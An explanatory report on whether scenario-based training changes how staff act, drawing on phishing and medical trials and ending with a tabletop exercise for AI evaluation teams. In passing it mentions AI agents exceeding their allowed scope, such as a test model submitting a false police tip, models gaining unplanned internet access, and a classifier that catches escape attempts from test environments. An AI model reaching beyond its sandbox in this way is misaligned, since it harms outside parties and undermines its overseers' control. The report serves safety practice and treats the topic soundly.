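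One possible reason is that an explanation from the system that made the error can make the error more persuasive. *Columbia DBMI's The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. They deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. A separate accuracy rating at least gives physicians a second opinion. Asking them to write down a diagnosis before they see the model's would also give them their own view to compare with it.

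### The cost of distrusting everything

The simplest way to stop people accepting wrong answers is to make them suspicious of every answer. A course full of examples of AI errors, such as hallucinated citations and missed tumours, might well do this. People who took it would catch more errors, but they would also reject good advice in favour of their own work, which may be worse.

In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru ran a randomised experiment in which high-school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the suggestions were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students accepted about half of the wrong suggestions, and the text didn't significantly reduce that. But those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions. The result may not apply to professionals at work, but a staff course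 with the same effect would make its participants worse at using the tool.

The harm from such distrust depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, before training, staff reject 20% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. Whenever they reject an output, they do the work themselves and get it right 70% of the time. One course teaches them to tell wrong outputs from right ones, so they reject 60% of the wrong ones and still only 5% of the right ones. Another course makes them suspicious of every output, so they reject 60% of the wrong ones but also 45% of the right ones.

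| Correct results per 100 tasks | AI wrong in 10 | AI wrong in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 56 |
| After learning to tell the difference | 93 | 70 |
| After learning to distrust everything | 82 | 64 |

If the AI is wrong half the time, the second course appears to work, raising the number of correct results from 56 to 64. At work, where the AI is wrong one time in ten, the same course lowers the number from 90 to 82. The staff behave identically in both columns, but at work far more of the AI's advice is correct, so they reject more good advice.

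Both physician trials with planted errors put them in half the cases. This was a sensible way to get enough errors to study with so few participants, but a physician who became more suspicious of everything could have scored better in those trials and done worse on a normal ward. General suspicion is less likely to explain the whole gain in the 2026 trial, because the traffic light showed physicians which cases to doubt. Still, an evaluation has to separate accuracy from general suspicion before an employer can rely on a higher score.

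The same arithmetic applies to practice sessions. If half the outputs in a session are wrong, staff may reasonably conclude that the tool is hopeless. The Berlin students saw one early failure among many correct diagnoses and responded by checking more. Checking took them only a few clicks, and nobody was waiting. A lawyer who needs an hour to verify a chatbot's summary may decide that the only practical choices are to accept it unchecked or stop using the chatbot.

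## Why training often fails to reach daily work

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They are unusually useful for testing whether training changes what staff do at work, because a security team can send a harmless imitation during a normal day and record who clicks. Recipients are busy with other things and have to notice the hazard unprompted, as an engineer has to notice a risky line in a test's instructions.

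Phishing tests are a simple form of scenario-based training. Staff make a decision in a realistic situation, and those who click a link usually land on a page that explains their mistake.

### Phishing tests on 19,500 hospital staff

The clearest test took place at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital system sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in all. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

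Staff in the four training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than those in the untrained group. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it is much smaller than the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of staff clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. The click rate for the holiday email was 31.0% in the untrained group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the training groups.

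The average includes people who had never clicked and therefore had never seen a training page, so the page may have helped those who did see it by more than 1.7 points. But training only the people who click is also a weakness of the method. Only about one person in ten clicked in a typical month, so most staff received no training that month, and hundreds who had avoided seven emails fell for the eighth. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

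All employees also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. This comparison can't show whether the course was better than no course, because a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months.

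More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the lessons. They had gone through the scenario but mostly skipped the debrief. The trial is therefore strong evidence against this way of giving feedback, but weaker evidence against practice with feedback that people take in.

### People who finish the lesson

A more hopeful result is that staff who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than staff who had been offered one but hadn't finished it. The lesson may not have caused this difference, though a vendor could easily advertise it that way.

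Employees were randomly chosen to be offered the lesson, but not to finish it. Suppose careful employees click on 10% of later emails and everyone else clicks on 15%. If all the careful employees finish the lesson and nobody else does, finishers will click a third less often than the others even if the lesson taught them nothing.

Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If careful people were simply more likely to finish lessons, those who finished the static pages should have done better too, and they didn't. This is a reasonable point, but the interactive lessons took more effort to finish. Employees had to answer every question, whereas they could finish a static page by reaching a button at the bottom. Staff completed 33% of the general static lessons and 16% of the general interactive ones. Finishing an interactive lesson may therefore be better evidence that someone is careful.

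Selection effects can also make training look harmful. Each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking again, but only people who kept clicking could complete several lessons.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) used records of 19,341 university employees to try to separate lasting differences between people from the effect of clicking and then seeing a training page. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The researchers conclude that lasting differences explain most of the repeat clicking. They estimate that the click and the training page together raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 points. The top of that range would account for about two-thirds of the raw gap, so their conclusion is safe only if the true effect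 is nearer the bottom. Even the bottom of the range suggests slightly more clicking after the training page, not less.

### Training content and reminders

Two trials from ETH Zurich help explain why the content adds so little. The earlier one, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a simulated phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half without training.

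In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. This could explain the extra clicks, although the questionnaire can't establish this. Trainers should still check what people believe has just happened.

The later trial separated the effect of the lesson from the effect of being caught. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who entered their login details got a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed.

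| Response to a failure | Failed two of the three tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

(The percentages are shares of those who failed at least once, between 127 and 151 people in each group.)

The warning email worked at least as well as the training page, even though it contained no lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly could often list the signs of a phishing email, but they had been busy and hadn't been thinking about phishing.

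This would explain the results, but the trial didn't test a reminder alone. Every reminder came with either a lesson or a threat that involved the employee's manager, and some people may have become careful because their manager was watching. An email saying only "that was a test" would have helped to show whether a reminder is enough. The finding that compulsory training did no better for people who had failed twice is even less certain, because it rests on a few dozen people.

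The reminder may also explain why training helped in this trial and backfired in the earlier one. The three emails in the later trial arrived over about six weeks, while the eight in the earlier trial were spread over 15 months. If people stay alert for a few weeks after being caught, only the later trial's emails were close enough together to show it.

### Compulsory lessons and other employers

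Compulsory training is harder to skip, but it can still fail to change what staff do. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a test on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Before any simulated phishing email arrived, one group had to watch videos and pass a quiz, and another also practised on example emails. A control group trained only after the study. Neither form of training significantly affected how many people clicked or how many reported the email. How hard the email was to spot mattered more, with click rates of 7% for easy ones and 15% for hard ones.

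The practice group's training was the closest of these to scenario-based training, so the lack of a detected benefit is discouraging. However, the control group was small because the firm had to train most of its staff to meet its obligations, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. More than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group received simulated phishing emails for a year, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But everyone was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The share of recipients fooled also varied from 0% to 36% depending on the email, so a run of easier-to-spot emails could have halved the rate without any learning.

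Across the wider field, training improves what people know more reliably than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 1.02 on predictors of behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes, and 0.36 on behaviour itself. The margin of error for behaviour runs from −0.09 to 0.80, which includes no effect.

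Recognising phishing is a narrow skill, and attackers design their emails to defeat it. An engineer planning a test has more time to think than someone clearing an inbox, and nobody is disguising the hazard. These studies therefore don't imply that a good exercise for engineers will fail, but they do show that an employer can infer little from a completed course.

### What helps people use their training

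Training can fail at work because people forget it or don't see that it applies. Researchers call remembering it "maintenance" and seeing that it applies "generalisation", according to QIC-WD, an American research centre on the child-welfare workforce.

*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) combined 89 studies to find out what predicts whether people use their training. People used it more when they had higher cognitive ability, were more conscientious and were more motivated, and when their workplace supported its use. Motivation and the workplace mattered more for open skills, such as leadership, than for closed skills, such as using a piece of software.

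Most safety judgement is an open skill, meaning that the right action depends on the case. An engineer can memorise which control stops a run, but has to judge whether a strange log justifies stopping it. That judgement also depends on what the engineer's manager said the last time somebody stopped a run, so a company's culture probably affects it more than it affects finding the control.

Some of these links look stronger than they are. Blume and colleagues found that relationships were inflated when the same people reported both the conditions and the transfer at the same time. Someone who is happy at work, for example, may describe their manager as supportive and also claim to use the training every day.

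Skills fade when people don't use them. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined studies of skill loss without practice and found that the average loss after more than a year was *d* = 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then performs worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training. Skill at mental tasks faded faster than skill at physical ones, so staff may struggle to remember how to assess an unfamiliar incident. Conditions at an AI developer are close to the worst case for retention because serious incidents are rare and the tools change between them.

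One possible remedy is to follow up after the course. *Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) describes a test of this with 195 doctoral students in biology and biomedicine who had taken a course on professional decision-making. A randomly chosen group then received monthly prompts for five months, asking what challenges they had recently faced, what they had done, and how they intended to use the course's strategies.

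The prompts didn't increase how often students reported using the strategies, although most of the 11 students interviewed thought the prompts had made them more reflective. Students who had scored poorly before the course still showed gains six months after it. Some of that gain may not reflect real improvement, because people chosen for a low first score tend to score higher the next time anyway.

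The result suggests that some kinds of follow-up aren't enough. A monthly form is weak support, though, because it can't give students more time or make supervisors welcome awkward questions about the data. The form may also have changed how students judged themselves, since thinking about their decisions every month may have made them notice more occasions when they didn't use a strategy.

### The case for engineered controls first

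Many safety specialists would say that people's conduct depends mostly on deadlines, incentives and the design of the systems they use, so an employer should change those before trying to change anyone's judgement. In the Columbia trial with machine-learning engineers, for instance, better data reduced bias more reliably than advice did.

Workplace safety has a standard way of expressing this priority. The hierarchy of controls, which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health promotes, ranks protective measures from most to least reliable. Applied to the false tip in Philadelphia, it might look like this:

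| Control | General idea | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | Drop the test that has a model invent tasks on other people's websites |
| Substitution | Replace it with something safer | Use copies of web pages that aren't connected to anything |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between people and the hazard | Block all form submissions in software |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Write better instructions, add a second reviewer, train staff |
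| Protective equipment | Shield whoever is exposed | Label everything the model sends as an automated test |

Training is in the fourth row because it works only if a person remembers it and acts on it every time. A software block works even when it is midnight, a deadline is close, and a new engineer is in charge.

OpenAI moved up this hierarchy in 2026. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

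The phishing research gives this side some support. In the earlier Zurich trial, the company also put warning banners on some employees' simulated emails. Employees who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times in total, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. The training page, tested in the same company with the same emails, made things worse.

Two details weaken the comparison. The banner was a well-timed reminder, but people still had to read it and act on it. And the company put banners only on the simulated emails, so in the experiment the warning was always right. A real filter would also flag some harmless messages, and staff might learn to ignore it. Ho and colleagues recommend stronger measures that protect even employees who have been fooled, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

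Removing discretion can also improve high-stakes professional decisions. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a 2025 review, highlights a standard obstetrics protocol that specified in advance which thresholds should trigger which actions. The protocol worked in practice, and the reviewers think the approach could transfer to other settings where similar decisions recur. They also found an effective police programme that combined instruction with simulator exercises, but it needed special equipment and trained facilitators. The review therefore suggests that practice can work but that a good protocol is easier to copy.

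### Cases that nobody wrote a rule for

People can only write a rule or build a barrier against a hazard they have foreseen. The instructions for the Philadelphia test prohibited several actions, but not the one the model took.

This is a good objection to lists of prohibited actions, but a weaker one to controls in general. If the test had used copies of web pages, the false tip would not have reached the police, and nobody would have needed to anticipate that a form might be submitted. A control that removes a whole capability covers cases its designers never imagined, but it also removes legitimate uses. A company that wants to know how its model behaves on the live web will eventually have to test it there, and somebody has to decide when and on what terms.

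Controls also fail, as the isolation did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and people have to notice the failure. An engineer who trusts the isolation has less reason to check the logs. OpenAI's continual testing of its containment should catch some of these failures even when nobody suspects a problem.

The 35-second halt also depends on human judgement, because the clock starts when somebody gives the order. A faster stop button wouldn't have helped Anthropic learn of the false tip any sooner. When a warning arrives, somebody has to decide whether it justifies stopping an expensive run, possibly with poor information and several colleagues waiting.

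However, the need for judgement doesn't show that training improves it. Varied practice didn't detectably help the Dutch pilots with an unrelated surprise, so a course may prepare staff for a truly new hazard no better than a rule would. The strongest argument for training is therefore that staff will meet many variations on familiar hazards that no control covers yet, and practice has a reasonable chance of helping with those.

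The evidence doesn't justify relying only on training or only on safer defaults. If engineers keep forgetting to block form submissions, the company should make blocking the default, which is cheaper and more reliable than teaching everyone. Training can then cover the remaining decisions, such as whether to grant an exception to the block, whether an odd result means the block has failed, and when to order a halt. There are fewer of these decisions than most courses try to cover, and the people who make them could practise them more often.

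### Incentives and the fear of speaking up

Engineered controls do little to help someone who sees a problem but is afraid to mention it. The trials of speaking-up courses in hospitals had mixed results, partly because people expected repercussions.

AI developers describe similar obstacles. In 2022, researchers interviewed 40 of them from around the world about ethical problems in their work. All but three knew about the ethical debates in their field, and 27 had been unsure in the previous five years what the right thing to do was. When the researchers asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 mentioned colleagues and 11 mentioned managers. Nine said there was nowhere to go, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics.

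The obstacle developers mentioned most often was incentives that reward profit and reputation. They also described pressure to launch quickly and how much attention it takes just to get a system working. Four said they had known what was right but had been unable to do it. Three left their team or company and did not see whistleblowing as a real option. The fourth stayed, but expected that anyone who dissented would struggle to be hired again. The employers lost the people who objected, as firms did when financial advisers left after a scandal.

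Forty volunteers can't show how common these experiences are, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. The interviews also predate ChatGPT's release, and the industry has changed a great deal since. Still, most of these developers had noticed a problem, and many had nowhere to take it. Another course on noticing problems wouldn't change that.

Companies can make it safer for staff to object. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to letting staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it. It also promised rules to protect them from retaliation and a way to take complaints about that executive to the board. It said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising an employer, to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. California's SB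 53 now requires the largest developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous internal channel and to provide monthly updates on what has happened to a report.

These protections matter most for serious accusations, especially against someone powerful. They are less useful to an engineer who has doubts about a test due to run tonight. There may be no noncompliance to report, and a monthly update would come too late. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a team of six, where everyone knows who asked about the web forms. And a manager can punish the engineer without dismissing them, for example by leaving them off the next interesting project.

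Phishing reports show how much easier escalation can be. In the earlier Zurich trial, employees could report a suspicious email by pressing a button, and they kept doing so for 15 months. About a tenth of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people received the same phishing email, the company would very probably receive a report within five minutes. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of their campaigns, someone reported the email before anyone clicked. A company doesn't need every employee to spot the hazard if one reports it early and someone acts on the report.

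The company in Zurich's trial could also tolerate false alarms, and employees didn't have to be sure an email was harmful before reporting it. Of 7,191 reports about emails that weren't part of the experiment, nearly half concerned harmless messages. Software sorted most of the reports, and staff had to rule on only 689, or about one and a half a day.

Rewards seem to matter less here than how easy it is to report. In the later trial, promising employees a box of chocolates for each correct report made no detectable difference, and several thought it odd to reward people for doing their job. But a small prize is a poor test of incentives in general, and a promotion that depends on launching on time is a much stronger incentive.

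Reporting an email from a stranger also carries little social risk. An engineer who questions a colleague's test may delay that colleague's work and turn out to be wrong, and the two still have to work together afterwards. A reporting button would make the first report easier, but the engineer will also notice how the manager responds. If the manager postpones the test for a day, checks the concern and thanks the engineer even when it proves unfounded, the rest of the team learns that objecting is safe.

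## Which design features work, with a full example

Researchers have tested several features of training exercises separately, mostly on soldiers, medical staff and students learning to use software. The results can help an AI company choose which features to use, although few come from studies of people who build AI.

### Debriefs

Debriefs are cheap and have better evidence behind them than most other features. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of *d* = 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. It counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed a specific event, drew on more than one source of information, and met to learn rather than to be appraised. A manager simply telling an engineer what went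 wrong would not meet this definition.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the average effect of debriefs as a 25% improvement. This corresponds to a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile of people who had no debrief, not to a quarter more work or a quarter fewer mistakes.

The outcomes were mostly behavioural, since the analysis covered only performance measures, such as simulator results, hospital records and experts' ratings. But 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations, and the six from real settings averaged 0.56. Many of the studies also lacked random assignment, so the teams that held debriefs may sometimes have been better to begin with.

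The evidence on how to run a debrief is less clear. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an average effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. A later meta-analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found a larger overall effect, which Muñoz et al. (2022) give as 0.79. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), which summarises that meta-analysis, teams did better when they led their own debriefs, while individuals did better with an expert. Objective records such as videos helped, although Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found no clear benefit from them. For an employer, holding the debrief probably matters more than perfecting its format.

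### Learning from mistakes

Error management training encourages people to make mistakes during practice. Learners get little guidance and hear messages such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies that compared this method with other training. The method's average advantage was *d* = 0.44. It was 0.80 on tasks that needed a new solution, but only 0.20 on tasks similar to those in the training.

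An AI company wants people to cope with new situations, so the larger figure is the more relevant one. However, 21 of the studies taught people to use software or search databases, and all but one were laboratory experiments. The outcomes measured what people did, but they don't show that anyone behaved differently at work. Learners also can't correct a mistake they don't know they have made, and the method had no significant benefit when a task gave unclear feedback.

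Most of the advantage may come from letting people explore. Encouraging errors added only 0.19 when the training already allowed exploration. In one study of a decision-making task, people told to avoid errors did about half a standard deviation better than people encouraged to make them. A safety exercise should therefore let people make a wrong decision and see its consequences, but there is little reason to praise them for the mistake.

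People can also learn from other people's mistakes. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters studied stories based on real incidents. Those who read stories containing a commander's errors later identified more problems in new scenarios than those who read only success stories.

### Good and bad examples

Behaviour modelling is a more structured method in which trainees learn a few rules, watch someone apply them, practise and get feedback. In 2005 Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan combined 117 studies of it. *Benefits of Training and Development for Individuals and Teams, Organizations, and Society* (Aguinis and Kraiger, 2009) reports that they found effects of around *d* = 1.0 on knowledge, but an average of 0.27 on behaviour at work. Results varied a lot between studies, so the details of the training may matter.

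QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training* (2021) summarises which training features helped people use what they learned at work. When people had to adapt a skill to different situations, showing both good and bad examples worked better than showing only good ones, though it could make the rules harder to learn. Trainees who already knew the job did better when they wrote the practice scenarios themselves. Transfer to the job improved when trainees set goals, when their supervisors took the same training, and when using the skills had consequences at work.

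When only one procedure is correct, trainers should show only that procedure. An AI company could contrast a good and a bad conversation about a worrying log, but it should demonstrate only the correct way to use the control that stops a run.

### An exercise for an evaluation team

Suppose an AI lab has to decide tomorrow morning whether to release an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. This evening the agent is booking appointments on copies of real websites in a test environment that should be offline. The copies use the real sites' web addresses, so a booking looks the same in the test log whether it went to the copy or to the real site. Only the security team's log of connections leaving the company can show which site received the booking.

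The scenario has no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. Public reports may miss many attacks, but it makes sense to start with an ordinary mistake.

Participants play their own jobs:

- An evaluation engineer reads the test log and writes a summary for the release review.
- An evaluation lead can pause or cancel the run.
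- A release manager needs the summary and asks whether any problem can wait until after the review.
- A communications officer would contact the owner of an affected website.
- The security engineer on call stays at their own desk and sends the traffic log only if the team asks for it.

A facilitator delivers messages and an observer notes the times. The team must decide whether the booking needs checking, what evidence would settle the matter, whether to continue the run, and whom to tell.

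There are two versions of the exercise, and chance decides which one a team gets. Participants know that some versions are harmless.

| Minute | Harmful version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer gets a 300-line test log and a summary form due at minute 30. One line records a completed booking at a physiotherapy clinic. | The same |
| 5 | The release manager asks for the summary early. | The same |
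| 10 | The colleague who set up the test writes, "It's offline, same as always." | The same |
| When the team asks | The traffic log shows a connection to the clinic's website. | The traffic log shows no outside connections. |
| 25 | The clinic asks about a booking for a patient who doesn't exist. | The release manager says that the review can't assess the agent's safety without tonight's results. |
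| 35 | The round ends. | The round ends. |

The booking line is the ambiguous cue, and the colleague's reassurance makes it harder to interpret. The colleague is sincere in both versions but right in only one. Axios reported a similar misunderstanding at Anthropic.

Participants will be more alert than on a normal evening because they know they are in an exercise. Giving the engineer a summary to write offsets this a little, since finding the odd line isn't the official task. The release manager's requests add time pressure. Aguinis and Kraiger describe a study of 79 US Navy trainees in which practice under stress helped trainees perform a new task and cope with a new source of stress.

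In the harmful version, the team should cancel the run, preserve the logs and have someone call the clinic that evening. In the harmless version, a short pause to check is reasonable, but cancelling the run would be wrong because the reviewers would not get the safety results and might have to decide without them.

To get the traffic log, the team has to contact the on-call engineer through the lab's real reporting channel, with "EXERCISE" at the start of the message. This tests whether people can find the channel and whether anyone answers. The evaluation lead also uses the real stop control, but on a dummy job. Nobody contacts the real clinic, and a real incident ends the exercise immediately.

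### The scoring sheet and the debrief

The lab should agree on good answers before the exercise. Similarly, the scenario document for an AI tabletop exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists "desired discussion outcomes", according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*.

| Decision | Two points in the harmful version | Two points in the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone questions the booking before minute 25. | The same |
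| Checking | The team looks at the traffic log before accepting the colleague's word. | The same |
| Running the test | The lead cancels the run and preserves the logs. | The lead continues the run, or resumes it within five minutes of seeing the traffic log. |
| Reporting | The on-call engineer acknowledges that the agent reached the clinic. | The team tells the on-call engineer that the question is settled. |
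| Telling others | Someone agrees to call the clinic that evening, and the reviewers learn what happened. | The summary mentions the check, and nobody alarms the clinic. |

The team gets one point for an action that comes late or after a hint. A team that immediately cancels the run and alerts everybody without checking could score 8 out of 10 in the harmful version but only 2 in the harmless one. If the exercise used only the harmful version, that team would appear to have good judgement.

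Exercise scores should stay out of performance appraisals, because people who expect punishment are less willing to discuss their mistakes. This is compatible with the finding that consequences at work improve transfer, because a manager can give someone credit for raising a concern about a real test without knowing how they did in the exercise.

The team then leads its own 20-minute debrief, with the log and the observer's times in front of them. QIC-WD's summary gives the usual structure, which is to discuss what people expected, what happened, what went well and what could improve. For this exercise, the questions could be:

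1. What did we believe about the test environment, and why?
2. When did each of us first suspect a problem, and when did we say so?
3. What evidence could have proved us wrong, and when did we ask for it?
4. What made it easier or harder to question the colleague or the release manager?
5. What should we have done if the traffic log had shown the opposite?
6. What will we change, who will do it, and by when?

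The fifth question helps the team judge its decisions separately from how things turned out, and the facilitator should reveal the other version at that point. Anyone who missed the booking line can go through the log with an expert afterwards, since having an expert seems to help in individual debriefs.

After the debrief, the facilitator shows two short recordings. In one, an evaluation lead answers a worried engineer with "It's always been fine." In the other, the lead asks, "What would show us that it isn't offline?" The comparison is meant to teach participants to look for evidence that could disprove a reassuring assumption.

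The team tries a second, 15-minute scenario in which the agent may have sent a calendar invitation to a stranger. Whether it is harmless is again random. Finally, each person writes down one thing to do before their next real test. The whole session takes 90 minutes, including five for an introduction, ten for the recordings and five for writing down these goals.

### Evidence from AI staff and from other fields

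| Design choice | Main evidence | From people who build AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the team's own kind of project | Tailored stories helped practitioners identify new kinds of harm | Yes, but only for learning |
| Have participants play themselves | People reported using lessons from the Data Ethics Emergency Drill | Yes, but without a comparison group |
| Teach a specific check, not just caution | A reminder made engineers' algorithms more accurate but did little about bias | Partly, because the trial didn't test practice |
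| Hold a debrief | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | No |
| Let people make mistakes, then try again | Keith and Frese | No |
| Show good and bad examples, set goals and include managers | QIC-WD | No |
| Add time pressure | Aguinis and Kraiger | No |
| Vary the hazard | Varied practice helped pilots in a simulator | No |
| Include a harmless version | Students warned about ChatGPT's limits rejected more good advice | No |
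| Use the real reporting channel | Employees kept using a button for reporting phishing | No |

The harmless version and the real channel are the least certain choices. The evidence shows why they might be useful, but not that adding them to an exercise improves conduct. I would still include both, because the harmless version lets the lab count false alarms, and using the real channel might reveal a broken procedure even if participants learn nothing.

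### A benefits office and a hospital

A deployer can keep the same structure but should replace the dramatic discovery with routine work. In a benefits office, caseworkers could process 20 invented claims using an AI tool's summaries, two of which treat pay received every four weeks as monthly pay. Someone paid £1,300 every four weeks averages about £1,408 a month, because there are 13 payments a year. The tool's figure of £1,300 looks reasonable, but it could lead to an overpayment that the claimant later has to repay.

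Another summary correctly shows a sudden fall in income, caused by the claimant starting parental leave. Rejecting it would delay a payment for no reason. One more summary leaves out a document, since practice with false statements may not teach people to notice omissions. Most of the other summaries should be correct, as they would be at work.

Caseworkers first have to catch an error in one claim, then realise that it may affect others. They report it through the office's real channel, and a supervisor decides whether to stop using the tool for everyone or only for people paid every four weeks. Stopping it for everyone could delay hundreds of correct payments. Somebody also has to decide who will check past claims.

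A hospital could run an exercise using discharge summaries with a few plausible errors in drug doses. Staff would have to correct the summary in front of them, decide which other patients might be affected, and find a safe way to discharge people that evening. Brennen recommends a "short-term containment plan" for every AI system, because it can take weeks to find the cause of a failure. The exercise would test whether the hospital's plan covers what staff should do until the cause is found.

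### The Australian government's template

An organisation that can't build its own exercise can start with a free one. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) provides three tabletop exercises for Australian organisations that use AI. In one, a chatbot misleads customers. In another, a recruitment tool may be discriminating against applicants. In the third, a successful grant application contains inaccurate citations.

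Each exercise takes an hour and suits three to five people. Participants spend ten minutes on the introduction, ten on an initial discussion, thirty on new developments and ten on agreeing what to do. They don't see the scenario beforehand. At the end, they record up to three governance problems and one to three actions they could realistically take in the next few months.

If a participant says they would check the policy, the template usefully has the facilitator ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The grant scenario is also well chosen, because the organisation won the money. The guide warns that participants may dismiss the problem because the result was good. People often excuse near misses in the same way.

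However, the template is better for finding gaps in an organisation than for training an individual's judgement. The guide tells facilitators to avoid technical detail and not to seek a single correct answer. It has no individual scores, harmless version of the scenario or live reporting channel. These choices make the exercise easy for a small business to run, but a team could discuss the scenario thoughtfully without showing that anyone would spot a misleading answer at work.

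The guide also tells facilitators not to change the core scenario, although experienced trainees seem to benefit from writing their own. A sensible compromise would be to use the template unchanged the first time, then have staff write the next scenario about a tool they use. They could also add an example in which the AI is right.

### Frequency and cost

This evidence doesn't establish how often an AI team should practise. An annual session is probably too infrequent, because skills fade and tools change. The average study in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis included about three debriefs, so an employer shouldn't expect the same benefit from a single debrief. A reasonable starting point would be a full exercise every three months, with a five-minute test of the reporting channel each month and after any major change to it.

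Teams can also hold debriefs after real tests, including ones that went well. The average debrief in the analysis lasted about 18 minutes, or an hour and a half of combined staff time for a team of five. Longer sessions weren't associated with larger effects.

The lab exercise takes seven people 90 minutes, or 10.5 hours of staff time. At an assumed $150 an hour, each session costs $1,575, and four sessions a year cost $6,300 for one team. Writing the first scenario and creating convincing logs might take several more days, but other teams can reuse much of that work. The Australian exercise uses at most five hours of staff time, plus preparation.

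### Language models as role-players

Language models could make exercises cheaper by playing outside characters or producing new versions of a scenario. Some designers already use AI this way, and the National AI Centre says AI helped generate its scenario concepts. But Keiser reviewed 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology was usually a secondary consideration in research on debriefs, so there is little basis for assuming that a more sophisticated tool will teach people more.

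In the lab exercise, a model could play the clinic's receptionist and answer questions the scenario's author hadn't anticipated. It could also rewrite the clinic's email or change the kind of website. A person should write the traffic log and decide what happened, because a model that invents a new connection halfway through could turn a correct decision into a mistake.

I would have a real manager play the release manager, because the language models in the student role-play agreed too readily. The manager also gets practice at listening, and the engineer learns how that manager reacts.

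### When a scenario goes stale

A scenario loses much of its value once people know the answer. Changing the setting from a clinic to a restaurant won't help if everyone remembers to ask for the traffic log. The next version could put the decisive evidence somewhere else, or give the team an incomplete log and make them decide anyway.

New safeguards can also make a scenario obsolete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. At a company with such a system, an engineer may no longer be the first to notice an unexpected connection. A better exercise would begin with the alert and have engineers determine whether the block worked, whether anything got out earlier, and when it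 is safe to restart.

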